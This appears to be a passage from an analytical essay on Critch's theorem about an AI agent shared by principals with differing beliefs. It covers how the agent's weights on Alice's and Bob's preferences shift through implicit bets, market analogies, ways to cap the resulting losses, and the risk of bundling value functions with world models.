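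This is a good defense of people who disagree, but it raises a problem for Critch's own theorem, which assumes that the principals' beliefs are common knowledge. If apparent disagreements usually conceal missing information, the principals should look for that information before they sign anything. Critch seems to accept this. He told Filan that people can improve their beliefs, unlike their preferences, by sharing information, and that this was "completely missing from the paper". He also conceded that real people change their minds just by thinking, which the model doesn't allow.

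Sharing information first is the most attractive alternative to settling bets, but a principal may not want to share. Suppose Bob has already seen the cake and knows it is green. He gets 30 from the bet if he keeps quiet, but only 20 from an even split if he tells Alice, because there is then nothing left to bet on. Critch's 2017 paper suggests that principals might trade weight for information, so that Alice would give up some of her priority to learn what Bob knows.

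Reaching agreement can also take a long time. Scott Aaronson showed that two people with a common prior can probably get close to agreement after a number of messages that doesn't depend on how many states the world has. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops the common prior, on the grounds that an AI system won't share one with every person it works with. For two agents and one task, the bound on the number of messages then grows in proportion to the number of states, which is about a billion for a task with 30 yes-or-no features. For large tasks, some disagreement is therefore likely to remain when the agent has to start work.

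According to Critch, isolated researchers had taken an interest in shared agents of this kind by 2020, but no group had followed up on the work. Some recent papers address related questions. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that alignment has to be a negotiation among principals, because their preferences overlap less as their number grows, and the values everyone shares, such as justice, are too abstract to direct a system. It focuses more on conflicting values than on conflicting forecasts. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* covers both, and its positive result relies on the parties' agreement only where they rank the outcomes the same way. Alice and Bob rank them oppositely, so the result's conditions wouldn't require a robot to carry out the cake bet.

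### Markets that reward accurate traders

Filan suggested that people already live with the stock market, which pays those who know more. Critch answered that not everyone is content with it, and mentioned the Occupy Wall Street protests. A market that rewards prediction also concentrates wealth in the institutions that can afford to predict well.

Blume and Easley show that in a simple market where traders have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, prices equal the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. As money moves to better forecasters, prices become better forecasts, which anyone can use. Alice and Bob get no such benefit from their robot, because they already know each other's forecasts.

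A trader can lose wealth even if their estimates end up accurate. Blume and Easley find that, other things equal, markets favor traders who learn by Bayes' rule and start with fewer unknown quantities. In the cake example, suppose Alice is sure from the start that 60 percent of cakes are red, while Bob starts out treating every percentage as equally likely. After 100 cakes, 60 of them red, Bob's estimate is also almost exactly 60 percent, but Alice has about 8 times his weight because she predicted better while he was learning. After 10,000 cakes in the same proportion, she has about 80 times his weight.

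Filan also pointed out that investors who know little can protect themselves by buying an index fund. In the original example, Bob can do the equivalent by adopting the average of his own model and Alice's. He then gives any sequence of colors at least half the probability that she gives it, so her weight stays below twice his and the robot never leaves him without cake. On the first cake, this looks exactly like the feigned doubt described earlier, but Bob actually believes the averaged model.

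Whether mistaken traders are ruined depends on whether they can bet on everything. Blume and Easley find that such traders may survive in incomplete markets, where some bets are unavailable. Tarek Coury and a coauthor show that a range of beliefs survives in these markets, including some that never approach the truth.

### Limiting the losses

Blume and colleagues ask whether restricting bets would therefore help. In their main simulation, two groups of traders face a state whose true probability is 50 percent. One group knows this, and the other believes it is 55 percent. With unrestricted trade, the mistaken group's share of consumption falls on average from 49 to 43 percent over 100 periods. Its members think they have just been unlucky and expect to prosper. Their loss, compared with a world in which everyone knows the true probability, is equivalent to a permanent cut in consumption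 of about 6 percent.

They then let both groups' beliefs vary from 45 to 55 percent and looked at the worst result for the worse-off group. A borrowing limit of two years' average income improved that result by the equivalent of a permanent 2.7 percent increase in consumption. When the true probability could also vary over that range, the gain was 20 percent. A transaction tax also helped, but it only slows the losses and doesn't cap them as a borrowing limit does.

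For a shared agent, the obvious counterpart is a floor under each principal's weight. Suppose neither Alice's nor Bob's share of the weight may fall below 10 percent, so that the ratio never exceeds 9. After three red cakes, one green cake then makes the weights equal again, whereas without the floor it would take three. By their own beliefs, the floor only slightly lowers what each expects on the third day, from 29.2 to 28.5. But it doesn't help Bob if every cake is red, because a ratio of 9 still gives Alice all of them. Only a floor above one third would guarantee him half, and that would rule out the bet.

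Limiting the stakes works better in this example. If the robot uses every second cake for bets and splits the others, each person averages at least 10 a day however badly they predict. With a separate bet on each cake used for betting, each person expects 23.5 a day, which is still more than from always splitting.

The principals could also agree to judge policies ex post, by one set of probabilities instead of their own. Since nobody knows the true probabilities, Blume and colleagues judge market rules under many possible ones. They also describe a test by Markus Brunnermeier and others, which compares a weighted sum of everyone's utilities under every mixture of the parties' beliefs. With equal weights, the cake bet fails this test too, because an even split gives a larger total under every belief. The drawback, as Critch worried, is that Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet and may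 not buy a fairer robot that offers them 20.

### One agent with several candidate value functions

Candidate value functions can't consent or bargain. So for an agent that is unsure what it should value, the shift in weights is justified only if the observations are evidence about which candidate is right, as in ordinary learning.

A fact about the world can properly change the weight of a value function when the agent has inferred both from the same behavior. Suppose an agent sees a driver avoid the highway. Beforehand, it gave a probability of ½ to the driver disliking highways and, independently, ½ to a traffic jam. It also knows that the driver has checked the traffic and takes the highway unless there is a jam or they dislike highways. Three of the four combinations fit what the driver did, and the driver dislikes highways in two of them, so the agent now gives that value function a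 probability of 2/3. If the agent then sees that the highway is clear, it can conclude that the driver dislikes highways. If it sees a jam, the probability falls to ½, because the jam is enough to explain the choice.

In other cases, a value function and a world model are paired only because the agent learned or stored them as a package. Suppose one package contains a value function that counts animals as much as humans and a weather model that gives rain a 90 percent chance every day. The other contains a value function that counts only humans and a weather model that gives rain a 10 percent chance. Under the recursion, one rainy day raises the weight of the first value function from 0.5 to 0.9, and three rainy days make its weight 729 times that of the second, even though rain is not evidence about how much animals should count.

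The error comes from leaving out the mixed pairs, such as the first weather model with the second value function. If the agent includes them, Bayes' rule shows how much the rain should matter:

| Initial probabilities | Weight of the first value function after one rainy day | Weight once the agent is sure of the first weather model |
|---|---|---|
| Original packages ½ each, mixed pairs 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
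| Original packages 0.3 each, mixed pairs 0.2 each | 0.58 | 0.6 |
| All four pairs ¼ each | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The middle row might suit an agent that got each package from a different adviser and thinks careful forecasters are slightly more likely to be careful about ethics. Even then, no number of correct forecasts can raise the weight above 0.6. In the last row, the agent learns about the weather but keeps its value weights fixed, as in Harsanyi's formula.

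Bundling is especially risky for an agent that is supposed to stay cautious. Desai and colleagues describe the weight as the agent's belief about which utility function is "correct". If the two goals on the frozen lake were candidate value functions, a single slip on the ice would make the agent certain that goal 2 was the right one, and goal 1 would no longer affect its actions. A candidate can also lose weight because its world model started with more unknowns, as Bob's did with the 100 cakes, even after both models predict equally well.

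An agent can check for this by asking whether an observation would have been more likely if a different value function had been right, given everything else it knows. Given that the driver avoided the highway, a jam is certain if they don't dislike highways and has a 50% chance if they do. Rain is equally likely whichever value function is right, unless the agent has some reason to link the forecasts to the values. The check requires the agent to consider each value function apart from the world model it came with, which may be difficult if a single training process produced both.
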